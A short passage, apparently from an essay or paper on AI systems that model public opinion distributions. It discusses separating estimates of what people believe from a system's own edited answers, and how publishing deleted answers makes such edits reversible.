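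These arguments concern different uses. Wu and Bodhwani also separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. They ask developers to state whether they are estimating the human distribution or deliberately transforming it. One system can do both if it reports the unedited percentages when a user asks what the public thinks, and draws its own answers from the edited target.

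Some uses, such as simulated focus groups, fall in between because they are meant to describe opinions but have to speak in the first person to be useful. The unedited target seems right for these, provided that readers know the answers are simulated and have agreed to see them. If the developer edits the target anyway, publishing the deleted answers with their shares makes the edit reversible. Anyone can then multiply the remaining shares by 1 − e, where e is the total share deleted, and put the deleted answers back.
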